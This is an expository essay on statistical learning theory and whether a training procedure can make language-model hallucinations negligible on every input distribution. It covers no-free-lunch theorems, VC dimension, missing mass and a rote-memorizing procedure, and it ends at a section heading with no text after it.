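# Can one training procedure make hallucinations negligible on every input distribution?

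## The question and three ways to read it

A language model is a computer program that takes text, such as a question, and returns text, such as an answer. Developers make one by running a training procedure, which takes a large collection of examples and returns a finished model. Such models sometimes produce fluent but false answers, called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

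Mathematicians have published apparently contradictory answers to the question of whether better data and methods could bring the rate of hallucination close to zero for every kind of input. One group of theorems shows that, for some question-answering problems, every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. Another group shows that a single training procedure can make hallucination as rare as anyone likes, whatever inputs people send. Both results are correct, but they rest on different readings of the phrase "negligible on every input distribution". Distinguishing these readings requires a few definitions from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when rules learned from examples carry over to new cases.

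### Acceptable answers and the chance of missing them

An input distribution gives the probability of each possible input. If half of the questions sent to a birthday service ask for Albert Einstein's birthday, that question has probability 0.5. The ground truth maps each input to its set of acceptable answers. For the Einstein question, that set might contain only "14-03", or it might also include "14 March" and "I don't know". Whoever poses the problem decides which answers are acceptable.

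Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) set up the problem in these terms in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, and require only that every input have at least one acceptable answer. They regard this as a mild condition because even a question that nobody can settle has an acceptable answer. For example, if asked whether the continuum hypothesis (a claim about the sizes of infinite sets) is true, a model can answer that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove it.

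A model hallucinates on an input, in this formal sense, when its answer lies outside the acceptable set. The hallucination probability is the chance that this happens on an input drawn from the input distribution. Write h for the trained model, F for the ground truth and μ for the input distribution. Then

HP(h) = Pr[ h(s) ∉ F(s) ], with the input s drawn from μ.

Statisticians call this quantity the 0-1 risk, because each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0. Suppose half of all questions are about Einstein, three tenths are about Marie Curie, and the remaining fifth are about a retired teacher whose date of birth appeared once, in a local obituary. A model that is right about both scientists and wrong about the teacher has a hallucination probability of 0.2. If every question is about the teacher, the same model's hallucination probability is 1. For a model that picks its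 answers partly at random, the probability also takes that randomness into account, but Suzuki and colleagues consider only models that always answer a given input in the same way.

This definition is wider than the usual one. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" only for "plausible falsehoods", which they treat as a special case of error. The formal definition also covers garbled text, blank replies and refusals whenever the ground truth does not list them as acceptable. A procedure that makes all unacceptable answers rare therefore makes plausible falsehoods rare too. But a proof that no procedure can do this does not by itself rule out making plausible falsehoods rare, because a model might fail only by abstaining. An abstention is a reply that makes no claim, such as "I don't know", and a ground truth may or may not accept it. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always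 replies "I don't know" makes no errors if that reply counts as valid.

### What training supplies and what it leaves open

A training procedure is any rule that takes a set of training examples and returns a trained model. Pretraining a neural network on general text and then fine-tuning it on pairs of questions and answers is one such procedure. Another is a rule that ignores its examples and always returns a model that answers "01-01" to every question. Suzuki and colleagues do not require that a computer could carry out the procedure, so their negative results on training apply to any training algorithm, however clever.

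Training data are clean if the examples are drawn independently from the input distribution the model will later face, each with an acceptable answer. For the birthday service, this would be a random sample of real users' questions, each with the correct date. Real text is much less clean. Suzuki and colleagues concede that clean data is a strong assumption, though they say their argument essentially still holds if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. The assumption does not weaken an impossibility result, because a procedure that fails on clean data is unlikely to succeed on flawed data.

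Even clean data cover only part of what users may ask. The unseen mass, or missing mass, is the total probability of the inputs that do not appear in the training data. Suppose each of 1,000 people is equally likely to come up in a question. After 1,000 examples, the unseen mass is about 0.37 on average, because some people have come up several times and others never. After 5,000 examples, it is below 0.01. With a million equally likely people, 5,000 examples leave an unseen mass of about 0.995. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) points out that the unseen mass depends on the true distribution as well as the sample, so nobody can calculate it exactly from the data alone. It is not always small in practice, even for a service with an enormous history. Google reports that 15% of the searches it sees every day are new. Many are presumably old questions in new words,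 which a good model can still answer.

That ability requires an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a procedure prefer one answer to another on inputs it has not seen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a worked example. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers from 0 to 18, and three observations show that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule f(x) = x fits these observations and sends 0 to 0. The rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, also fits them but sends 0 to 9. In all, 19¹⁶ functions fit, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. Most people favour the first rule, but the three observations alone give no reason to do so. Birthdays are harder still, because knowing Einstein's doesn't help to predict the teacher's.

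One way to build in a bias is to decide before training which rules the procedure may return. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how much freedom such a class of rules leaves. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes to everyone born before a certain date" can give any one person either label. But they cannot give no to the older and yes to the younger of two people with different birth dates, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules of the form "yes to everyone born between two dates" can label two such people in all four ways, but cannot give yes, no, yes to three people in order of age, so their VC dimension is 2. The class of all yes/no rules over an unlimited supply of people can label any set of people in every possible way, however large the set, so its VC dimension is infinite.

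The VC dimension determines how much data a yes/no classifier needs in the worst case. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, recall the classical result that if some rule in a class of VC dimension d is correct, the best achievable worst-case error after n examples is, up to constant factors, d/n or 1, whichever is smaller. Enough data therefore makes the error small on all distributions at once if d is finite, but the worst-case error never approaches zero if d is infinite.

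### Three readings of "negligible on every distribution"

Under reading (a), a single trained model, fixed after training, must keep its hallucination probability below some small tolerance on every input distribution. A distribution can put all its probability on one question, so a single wrong answer anywhere violates this requirement. The requirement cannot always be met, because for some ground truths, every model that a computer can run errs on infinitely many inputs.

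Readings (b) and (c) concern a training procedure, which gets fresh examples from each distribution before its model is tested on that distribution. The promise here needs a tolerance and a confidence level. The tolerance ε is the hallucination probability that the model must stay below. The confidence level 1 − δ is the minimum probability, over the random draw of the training data, that it does so. The promise needs a confidence level because the draw can be unlucky. For instance, every example in the sample might concern Einstein. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of training draws must produce a model that hallucinates on fewer than 1% of questions.

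Let A be the procedure, m the training-set size, and T a set of m or more clean examples drawn from μ, with answers acceptable under F. Reading ∃ as "there is" and ∀ as "for every", the two promises are:

(b) ∃A ∀ε, δ ∃m ∀μ ∀F: Pr[ HP(A(T)) < ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

(c) ∃A ∀ε, δ ∀μ ∃m ∀F: Pr[ HP(A(T)) < ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Readings (b) and (c) differ only in the order of "∃m" and "∀μ". In (b), the theorist chooses a training-set size knowing only the tolerance and confidence level, and that size must suffice for every distribution. This is called a uniform guarantee. In (c), the guarantee is non-uniform because the theorist also knows the distribution and can choose a larger size for a more difficult one. Swapping quantifiers in this way can make a true statement false. For example, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

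Suzuki and colleagues show that reading (b) is false. For any training procedure and any training-set size, some ground truth and input distribution make the average hallucination probability at least one half. They also show that reading (c) is true, by proving that a procedure that only memorizes its examples satisfies it.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, had already reconciled the corresponding pair of results for classifiers by the same observation about the order of choices. The uniform guarantee fails because, for any fixed training-set size, some distribution and labelling are bad for that size. The non-uniform guarantee holds because, once the distribution and labelling are fixed, some size is large enough. Suzuki and colleagues state a slightly stronger version than the textbook does, since their training-set size may depend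 on the distribution but has to work for every ground truth.

A uniform guarantee tells someone paying for data how many examples to budget for, while a non-uniform one promises only that some number will eventually be enough. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note, the buyer can still test each trained model on held-out examples to see whether it has reached the target. But if it hasn't, the non-uniform guarantee doesn't indicate how many more examples to buy. Bousquet and colleagues cite a result that makes this precise for classifiers with no restriction on the rule to learn. For any training procedure and any rate at which the error is supposed to shrink to zero, however slow, there is a distribution on which the procedure's error exceeds that rate infinitely often as the number of examples grows.

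A uniform guarantee is also made for a particular family of distributions. Reading (b) fails for the family of all distributions, but that doesn't settle whether it holds for a smaller family that includes the ones people care about.

### Worst cases and the questions people ask

How relevant a theorem about all distributions is to practice depends on which distributions make it true. Bousquet and colleagues object to the uniform guarantee because it lets the worst distribution change with the size of the training set. In practice, the source of the data stays fixed while the developer collects more from it. The developer therefore observes the learning curve for that one source, which plots the error against the number of examples, n. The uniform guarantee describes the upper edge of the learning curves for all possible sources. Every curve may fall exponentially fast while the upper edge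 falls only in proportion to 1/n, because a different curve is on top at each n. To see that upper edge in an experiment, one would have to train on many different sources and keep only the worst result.

The failure of reading (b) therefore does not produce any one distribution on which learning is hopeless. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026), which draws the same distinction for a problem in economics, explains that producing one would be much harder, because the same distribution would have to remain difficult at every sample size. Since reading (c) holds, no such distribution exists for the memorizing procedure.

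The distributions behind the impossibility result also look little like language. In the proof by Suzuki and colleagues, the inputs are uniformly distributed over a finite set of strings, and the ground truth is one that defeats the procedure. They do not consider the result a practical obstacle, because a uniform guarantee becomes possible once the developer knows a lower bound on the share of inputs up to each length. They think such bounds are easy to obtain without knowing anything about syntax or meaning. They also say that the enormous training sets in their theorems are not necessary in practice, and conclude that a theory of realistic data requirements has to assume something about natural language. That seems right, and it fits the fact, which Ebtekar and colleagues stress, that living things and machines often learn well despite such theorems. It leaves open which assumption to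 make and whether a given model's inductive bias suits its users' questions.

The worst case still matters for two reasons. First, some real questions, such as those about people's birthdays, have no pattern to learn, so the unseen mass is a practical concern for them however regular the rest of language may be. Second, users' questions may not follow the distribution that supplied the clean training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which training data may seldom contain and some models may get wrong. Even the non-uniform guarantee covers only the training distribution, so it no longer applies when users' questions come from a different one.

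## The no-free-lunch theorem for classifiers

Classifiers, which are models that answer only yes or no, are the easiest case for seeing why no training-set size works for every distribution. Suppose the birthday service has to say whether a person was born in the first half of the year. The right answers for some people don't settle the answer for anyone else. Several "no-free-lunch" theorems formalize this observation, and two are easy to confuse. David Wolpert proved that all training procedures do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible ground truth. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David proved in their textbook that every training procedure does badly on some ground truth that another procedure would get right. Both proofs use the observation above, but the textbook theorem is the one that rules out a uniform guarantee.

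### Wolpert's theorem about averages

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) counts errors only on inputs outside the training set, so memorizing the training examples does not in itself lower the error. If every ground truth has equal weight, all training procedures have the same average error by this measure. For yes/no answers, that average is 1/2, the same as guessing by coin flip.

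Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. Each of the eight resulting kinds is either tasty or not. After a procedure has trained on six kinds, four possibilities remain for the other two: both are tasty, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Whatever the trained model predicts, it is right about both kinds in one case, about one kind in two cases, and about neither in one. Its error averaged over the four cases is therefore 1/2, however it uses the first six kinds. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states more generally that for every distribution on which a classifier does well on unseen points, there is an inverse one on which it does badly.

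The theorem has an absurd-sounding consequence for cross-validation, which developers often use to choose between training procedures. They hold back part of the data, train each candidate on the rest and keep the candidate that does best on the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the candidate that does worst. Wolpert showed that, loosely speaking, each method beats the other on equally many ground truths.

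The theorem's equality holds for the 0-1 loss but not for some other losses, such as the squared error (Wolpert, 1995). Suppose we write yes as 1 and no as 0. A model that always answers 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on every input, while a model that answers 0 or 1 on unseen inputs averages 0.5 on them. Hedging therefore lowers the squared error. The hallucination probability is a 0-1 loss, so hedging doesn't lower it unless the ground truth accepts an abstention.

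The equal weighting has attracted more criticism. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all ground truths are equally likely, the labels of different inputs are independent coin flips, and a million examples reveal nothing about the next input's label. They add that Wolpert never justified this assumption. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert denies advocating it and describes the uniform average as a tool for comparing procedures. On this view, nobody can formally justify preferring one procedure to another without some assumption about which ground truths are likelier.

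This dispute matters less for guarantees. If a procedure's average error on unseen inputs is 1/2, then at least one ground truth must give it an error of 1/2 or more, regardless of which ground truths are likely. The textbook theorem turns this into a statement about training-set sizes.

### The worst-case theorem and its proof

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that every training procedure for yes/no answers can fail when the training-set size m is smaller than half the number of possible inputs. For each such procedure and m, there is some input distribution and ground truth for which the trained model has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the training data. Some classifier makes no errors on the same distribution, so the difficulty doesn't come from noisy labels or ambiguous questions.

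Sutherland's (2023) lecture notes, *Lower Bounds / No Free Lunch*, give a short version of the proof. It uses 2m equally likely inputs, which can be labeled yes or no in 2²ᵐ ways. Because it is hard to say in general which labeling will defeat a given procedure, Sutherland flips a fair coin for each label and works out how the procedure does on average.

The m training examples cover at most m of the 2m inputs, so at least half of the inputs are missing from the training data. A new input is therefore unseen with probability at least 1/2.

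On an unseen input, the model's answer can depend only on the training examples and the procedure's random choices. Neither carries information about the coin flip for that input, so the answer is wrong with probability 1/2. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David get the same result without coin flips by pairing labelings that differ only on the unseen input. Both labelings in a pair produce identical training data, so the model gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one of them.

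The average error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, even if the model is right about every input it has seen. This average is over both labelings and training draws. The labelings cannot all give less than their average, so at least one of them, which we call g, has an expected error of 1/4 or more. Although the argument used coin flips to find g, g itself is a fixed ground truth, and a classifier that answers according to g makes no errors. Mathematicians call this kind of existence proof the probabilistic method, and often credit it to Paul Erdős.

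An expected error of 1/4 does not yet show how often a training run goes badly. Let q be the probability that the error is 1/8 or more. In those runs the error is at most 1, and in all other runs it is below 1/8. The expected error is therefore at most q + (1 − q)/8. Since it is also at least 1/4,

1/4 ≤ q + (1 − q)/8,

which gives q ≥ 1/7. Sutherland calls this step "reverse Markov", because Markov's inequality normally limits how often a quantity is large, whereas here it limits how often the error is small. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, has written out the whole argument in a form that a computer can check, with an error strictly greater than 1/8.

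Suppose a developer promises that training on m examples will bring the error below 1/8 with 90% confidence on every distribution. If there are more than 2m possible inputs, then by the theorem there is a distribution on which the error is 1/8 or more in at least one training run in seven, which exceeds the 10% the promise allows. If the set of possible inputs is unlimited, this is true for every m, so no number of examples is enough to keep the promise for all yes/no problems over those inputs.

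Sutherland stresses that the hard distribution depends on the procedure as well as on m, so a different procedure may do well on it. A procedure that ignores its examples and always returns g would be perfect on it, but only by luck, since nobody knows in advance that g is the ground truth. This form of the no-free-lunch result uses coin flips only in its proof. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer it to Wolpert's because it does not need to assume that all ground truths are equally likely.

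### Four people and two examples

A small example illustrates both theorems. Four people are equally likely to come up, and the training data consist of two random draws, which may pick the same person twice. A given person is missing from both draws with probability (3/4)² = 9/16, so the expected unseen mass is also 9/16. Counting cases gives the same result. The two draws coincide with probability 1/4, leaving an unseen mass of 3/4, and otherwise leave an unseen mass of 1/2, so the average is 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 9/16. Averaged over all labelings, half of the answers about unseen people are wrong, so the average error is at least 9/32, or about 28%.

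There are 16 ways to label four people yes or no. The table compares two procedures, both of which reproduce the labels of their two examples perfectly. For anyone outside those examples, the first procedure answers "no". The second gives the label its two examples share, or "no" if they disagree.

| People whose true answer is yes | Number of labelings | Expected error, always "no" | Expected error, majority answer |
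|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 14.1% | 18.8% |
| 2 | 6 | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 42.2% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 56.3% | 0% |
| Average over all 16 | | 28.1% | 28.1% |

The two procedures have exactly the same average error, as Wolpert's theorem requires, even though the majority rule looks more sensible because it learns something from its examples. The majority rule does much better when everyone's answer is yes but worse when the answers are mixed. Each procedure's error is also well above 9/32 on some labelings, with a worst case of 56.3% for the first procedure and 37.5% for the second.

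A third procedure could memorize its examples and label everyone else by coin flip. Its expected error would be 9/32 on each of the 16 labelings. No procedure can have a lower worst-case error, because a procedure's worst case is never below its average over the labelings.

### More inputs and more possible answers

The same reasoning works for any number of inputs and answers. Suppose there are N equally likely inputs and p possible answers, of which exactly one is acceptable for each input. A particular input escapes all m training draws with probability (1 − 1/N)ᵐ, which is therefore the expected unseen mass. If the ground truth picks the acceptable answer at random, the model's answer to an unseen input is wrong with probability 1 − 1/p. Averaged over all ground truths, the expected error is therefore at least

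(1 − 1/N)ᵐ × (1 − 1/p).

A procedure that remembers every example achieves exactly this average. As before, the expected error is at least this average for some ground truth.

With N = 4, m = 2 and p = 2, the formula gives 9/32, as in the table. With N = 2m and p = 2, it gives slightly more than the 1/4 in the textbook proof, and about 0.30 when m is large. The textbook value is lower because the proof allows for the case where all m examples are different people.

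Both factors can approach 1. The first does so when there are far more inputs than examples, and it is about 0.995 in the earlier case of a million people and 5,000 examples. The second depends on how many answers are possible. The average error is about 0.50 if the question is whether someone was born in the first half of the year (p = 2), and about 0.99 if the question is which day of the year they were born on (p = 365).

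The reverse Markov step also gives a much stronger bound. If the expected error is M, then for any λ below M, the error is at least λ with probability at least (M − λ)/(1 − λ). For the million birthdays, some ground truth therefore makes the model wrong on at least 90% of questions in at least 92% of training runs. In the yes/no theorem, the bound was an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

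Free-form text is worse than yes/no labels because random guessing gets a yes/no answer right half the time, so the average error need not exceed about 1/2, even without training data. A randomly guessed birthday is right only once in 365 attempts, and a random string of text is almost never right. Text also provides more inputs. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 206 trillion possible strings of ten characters, so it is always possible to find far more inputs than a given training set contains.

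A question often has many acceptable free-form answers, but this doesn't necessarily make hallucinations less likely. If the k acceptable answers are chosen at random from the p possible ones, the second factor becomes 1 − k/p. For example, if there are ten ways to write each date, there are 3,650 possible answers, ten of them acceptable, and the chance of a lucky guess is still 1 in 365. The calculation fails only if some answer, such as "I don't know", is acceptable for every question.

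Suzuki and colleagues prove a version for p answers in an appendix and use it to show that no fixed training-set size is enough for a language model. For any m up to half the number of inputs, some ground truth gives an expected error of at least (p − 1)/(2p). This bound is 1/4 for yes/no answers and rises towards 1/2 as the number of answers grows. It never exceeds 1/2 because, like the textbook's bound, it assumes only that half of the inputs are unseen. By the formula above, the worst case can be close to 1 when there are many more inputs than examples.

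### What a finite VC dimension restores

The proof of the worst-case theorem needs a set of 2m inputs that can be labeled in every possible way. If the ground truth must come from a particular class of rules, such a set can have at most d inputs, where d is the class's VC dimension. Sutherland therefore states the theorem for classes: if m is at most d/2, every procedure fails on some ground truth in the class, with the same error of 1/8 and probability of 1/7. If d is infinite, this holds for every m.

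If d is finite, the argument gives a weaker bound as the number of training examples, m, grows. Sutherland shows this with a distribution that gives nearly all the probability to one input and divides a small share, (d − 1)/(4m), among d − 1 others. With probability at least 7%, the training data contain no more than half of these rare inputs. The worst-case theorem then applies to them, but errors on them add little to the overall error because the inputs are so rare. Every procedure therefore has some distribution on which its error exceeds (d − 1)/(32m) with probability at least 1/100. For d = 101 and m = 10,000, this bound is only about 0.0003.

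This lower limit does not rule out a guarantee, which is easiest to derive for a finite class of K rules, one of which is correct. Let the procedure return any rule that fits all m examples. A rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs fits them all with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The probability that at least one such rule fits them all is therefore at most K(1 − ε)ᵐ, and ln(K/δ)/ε examples are enough to bring it below δ. For a million rules, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, that is 1,682 examples. The calculation does not depend on the input distribution, so the same number is enough for every distribution.

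An infinite class can also have such a guarantee if its VC dimension is finite, because this limits how many ways the class can label a given sample. The earlier rules that label everyone born between two dates "yes" have a VC dimension of 2. There are 1,048,576 ways to label 20 people yes or no, but if their birth dates all differ, these rules can produce only 211 of them. For any class with a finite VC dimension, the number of possible labelings grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of people. The chance that a bad rule fits all the examples falls exponentially, which eventually outweighs this growth. Sutherland's notes call the equivalence between a finite VC dimension and a uniform guarantee the fundamental theorem of statistical learning.

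The results so far assume that the class contains the correct rule. If it doesn't, the procedure can at best find the rule in the class with the lowest error. The standard method, empirical risk minimization, returns the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that, with K rules in the class and m training examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule by at most √(ln K / 2m), whatever the distribution. With a million rules and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 2.6 percentage points. But if the best of the million rules is wrong on 30% of inputs, the bound on the expected error is 32.6%, and more data cannot bring the error below 30%.

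Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the 30% the approximation error and the remaining gap the estimation error. A developer who adds more rules to the class may reduce the approximation error but will need more data to keep the estimation error down. In the case of birthdays, names reveal very little about months of birth, so even the best rule in a small class of rules that look only at names would be wrong about almost half of the people. Empirical risk minimization would still meet its guarantee, but the rule it found would be hardly better than a coin flip.

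This also explains why the guarantee is consistent with Wolpert's theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare empirical risk minimization with its opposite, which returns the rule that makes the most mistakes on the training examples. With enough data, the first method does almost as well as the best rule in the class, and the second does almost as badly as the worst. They consider it an aberration to say that the two are equally justified. Wolpert's theorem still holds because if the labels of a large population are coin flips, the best and worst rules in a small class are both wrong about half the time. The choice between the methods matters only when some rules in the class are better than others.

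Wolpert also concluded, in apparent conflict with the guarantee, that one cannot infer that the error on unseen inputs is probably small, even if the training error is low, the VC dimension is small and the training set is large. Suppose that labels are coin flips and that one of a million rules fits 50 different training examples perfectly. The chance of this is less than one in a billion, but if it happens, the rule will still be wrong about half of the unseen inputs on average. The guarantee is only that misleading samples are rare. Judging whether a particular sample is misleading requires a view about which ground truths are plausible.

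The VC dimension cannot supply that view. Sutherland points out that reversing the answers of every rule in a class on an arbitrary set of inputs produces a new class with the same VC dimension. The new rules may look like nonsense, but the same guarantee applies to them. A developer can therefore use the VC dimension to work out how many examples it takes to find nearly the best rule in a class, but not whether that rule is any good.

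## A memorizing procedure that eventually succeeds on every distribution

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a training-set size that works for every distribution, but a procedure can still succeed on each distribution once it has enough examples from it. Suzuki and colleagues achieve this with a memorizing procedure that stores every training question with its answer and later looks the answers up. It doesn't search for a pattern in the data or restrict the ground truth to a class of rules.

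### How the memorizer works

The procedure, which Suzuki and colleagues call the Rote Memorizer, starts with an empty dictionary. It goes through the training examples in order and stores each answer under its question. If a question comes up again, the newer answer replaces the older one. The trained model gives the stored answer to any question in the dictionary and an empty string to any other input. It compares questions character by character, so "When was Einstein born?" and "When was Einstein born" count as different questions.

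If the training data are clean, every stored answer is acceptable, and the memorizer can hallucinate only on inputs it has not seen. Its hallucination probability is therefore at most the unseen mass. An input with probability p is missing from all m training draws with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, so the expected unseen mass is the sum of p(1 − p)ᵐ over all inputs. In the earlier example with Einstein, Curie and the retired teacher, this expected mass is about 13% after five examples, 3% after ten and 0.3% after twenty.

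The memorizer provably satisfies reading (c), the non-uniform guarantee, on every distribution over finite strings of characters. This holds even if no computer could work out the ground truth.

### The proof

There are infinitely many strings, so no finite training set contains them all. The proof therefore sets aside two groups that are too improbable to matter and shows that the training data probably contain all the other strings.

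Every string has a finite length, so the probability that an input has at most L characters approaches 1 as L grows. There is therefore a cutoff L for which all longer strings together have probability at most ε/2. Let k be the number of strings with at most L characters.

The second group consists of the short strings that each have probability below ε/(2k). There are at most k of them, so their total probability is less than ε/2. Suzuki and colleagues reach the same threshold by ranking the short strings from most to least likely and cutting off the tail.

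Each remaining string has a probability of at least ε/(2k). It is missing from all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε/(2k))ᵐ, which is no more than exp(−mε/(2k)). Since at most k such strings remain, the probability that one or more of them is missing is at most

k · exp(−mε/(2k)).

This is at most δ if m is at least (2k/ε) ln(k/δ). With that many examples, the dictionary contains every remaining string with probability at least 1 − δ. The model can then err only on the two groups set aside, whose total probability is less than ε.

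The calculation doesn't use the ground truth, so the same m works for all ground truths. It depends on the distribution only through the cutoff L. A developer who knows a length that at most ε/2 of the inputs exceed can therefore calculate m in advance, which makes a uniform guarantee possible. The memorizer itself doesn't use L, which appears only in the proof.

### How many examples it takes

With the earlier alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ strings of up to ten characters. If at most 0.5% of inputs are longer than that, the formula requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ examples for an error of 1% with 99% confidence. If eight billion people each supplied 100 examples a day, collecting them would take about 5,500 years.

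A shorter argument shows that fewer training examples are enough. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, bound the contribution p(1 − p)ᵐ that a single string makes to the expected unseen mass. This contribution is small for very rare strings, because their probability is small, and for common strings, because the training data almost certainly include them. It is largest at p = 1/(m + 1), where it is still less than 1/(em), with e ≈ 2.718. The k short strings together contribute at most k/(em). In the example, 1.6 × 10¹⁶ training examples bring this below 0.5%, leaving the rest of the 1% tolerance for the long strings.

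This bounds only the average over training draws, but the unseen mass is seldom far above its average. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* restates McAllester and Ortiz's result that the unseen mass exceeds its average by more than √(ln(1/δ)/m) with probability at most δ. For 1.6 × 10¹⁶ examples and 99% confidence, this margin is about two parts in a hundred million. The second proof therefore needs about a hundred times fewer examples than the first, which reduces the collecting time from 5,500 years to 55. The first proof needs more because it requires every likely string to have appeared, whereas the second allows some to be missing as long as their total probability is small.

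The number of examples needed grows quickly with length, because each additional character multiplies the number of possible strings by 27. The question "when was marie curie born" has 25 characters. A guarantee covering all strings up to that length, with the same tolerance and confidence, would need about 5 × 10³⁷ examples by the shorter argument.

These totals are for the worst distribution over the short strings. When people ask only a limited range of questions, the memorizer needs far less data, however long the questions are. With a million equally likely questions, about 4.6 million examples bring the expected unseen mass down to 1%, and 37 million are enough whatever the questions' probabilities. Berend and Kontorovich also show that this bound is nearly the best possible. For example, if one question has nearly 97% of the probability and the others share the rest equally, the expected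 unseen mass is still above 1% after 29 million examples.

No such ceiling exists when the supply of strings is unlimited. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for any sequence of numbers below 1 that decreases to zero, however slowly, some distribution keeps the expected unseen mass above that sequence at every sample size. For example, some distribution has an expected unseen mass after m examples that always exceeds 1/log₁₀(m + 10). A billion examples would leave more than 11% unseen, and getting down to 1% would take at least about 10¹⁰⁰ examples. The memorizing procedure still eventually succeeds on this distribution, but nobody could collect enough data to get there.

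Suzuki and colleagues describe the memorizer as a tool for the proof and do not recommend it for practical use. They wanted to answer earlier papers that presented hallucination as an innate limit of language models, so they assumed as little about language and the ground truth as those papers did. They also prove that, without further assumptions, even a more sophisticated procedure needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with input length.

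They conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the limits of what computers can compute. They acknowledge that this holds whether or not anyone could realistically collect the required data. The theorem therefore rules out one explanation of hallucination without showing that the remaining causes can be fixed. Collecting enough data might take another year, or so long that it would never be practical.

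### Why strings make this easy

The proof works because the set of finite strings is countable, meaning its members can be put in a numbered list. The probabilities along the list add up to 1, so some finite initial stretch contains all but a tiny share of the total. A finite dictionary can cover that stretch. The model still returns a blank for infinitely many strings, but their combined probability is tiny.

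Memorizing can fail when the inputs are real numbers. Suppose the input is a patient's exact body temperature, with unlimited decimal places, and temperatures vary continuously. The chance that a new patient's temperature exactly matches an earlier one is zero, so the unseen mass stays at 1 however many patients are in the training data. A dictionary of stored answers is useless here, and the procedure has to use the answers for some inputs to work out the answers for others.

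Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, showed that a training procedure can eventually succeed without assumptions about the distribution. One of Stone's methods predicts the answer for a new input by averaging the answers of its nearest neighbours in the training data. *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates* (1994) credits Stone with first pointing out that such methods exist, and states that it is enough for the number of neighbours to grow without limit as the training set grows, while their share of it shrinks to zero. The growing number averages out random errors in the answers, and the shrinking share keeps the neighbours close to the new input.

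Statisticians call a procedure universally consistent if, on every distribution, its expected error approaches the lowest error that any rule could achieve. Bousquet and colleagues cite later work showing that such procedures exist in any separable metric space, meaning a space with distances between points and a countable set that has members arbitrarily close to every point. On clean data, where the lowest possible error is zero, the memorizer's guarantee is the simplest case of universal consistency. It requires no notion of distance, because the same inputs eventually recur.

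Countability matters even more when the examples depend on each other, as a user's second question often depends on the first. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017) considers procedures that succeed on every source of such data on which some procedure can succeed. If the model must stay fixed after training, a procedure like this exists if and only if the set of inputs is countable. The procedure in the proof, like the memorizer, may answer arbitrarily on inputs it has not seen.

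*Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) proves that memorization is also optimal in this sense when learning continues during use and there is no limit on the loss from one mistake. The paper presents this as partly a negative result, since memorization does as well as any other method there because the sources that allow learning at all are "rather trivial".

### Wrong answers and changing questions

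The memorizer depends heavily on correct training answers. Suppose 5% of the examples for each question carry a wrong answer. The memorizer stores whichever answer came last, so about 5% of its stored answers are wrong, and more data won't reduce that share. A better version would keep all the answers to a question and return the most frequent one. If 30% of the examples give the same wrong answer and the rest give the right one, the majority is wrong about 22% of the time with three copies of the question and 8% with eleven. This version needs training data that repeats each likely question several times. It also fails on popular misconceptions, because if most examples give the same wrong answer, additional copies make the model more likely to repeat it.

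Answers can also go out of date. Suzuki and colleagues assume that the ground truth doesn't change over time, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for a question such as who the prime minister is. The memorizer would keep giving the answer stored in its dictionary even after that answer was no longer acceptable.

The guarantee covers only the training distribution, but the memorizer can still do well if users' questions are distributed somewhat differently. If no question is more than 100 times as common in use as in training, the error on users' questions is at most 100 times the unseen mass of the training distribution. An unseen mass below 0.01% therefore keeps that error below 1%, and the memorizer can reach this with more data. But more data doesn't help the memorizer with questions that have zero probability in training, such as questions about someone whose name never appears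 there. A model that recognizes paraphrases or patterns might answer some of these, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Limited storage

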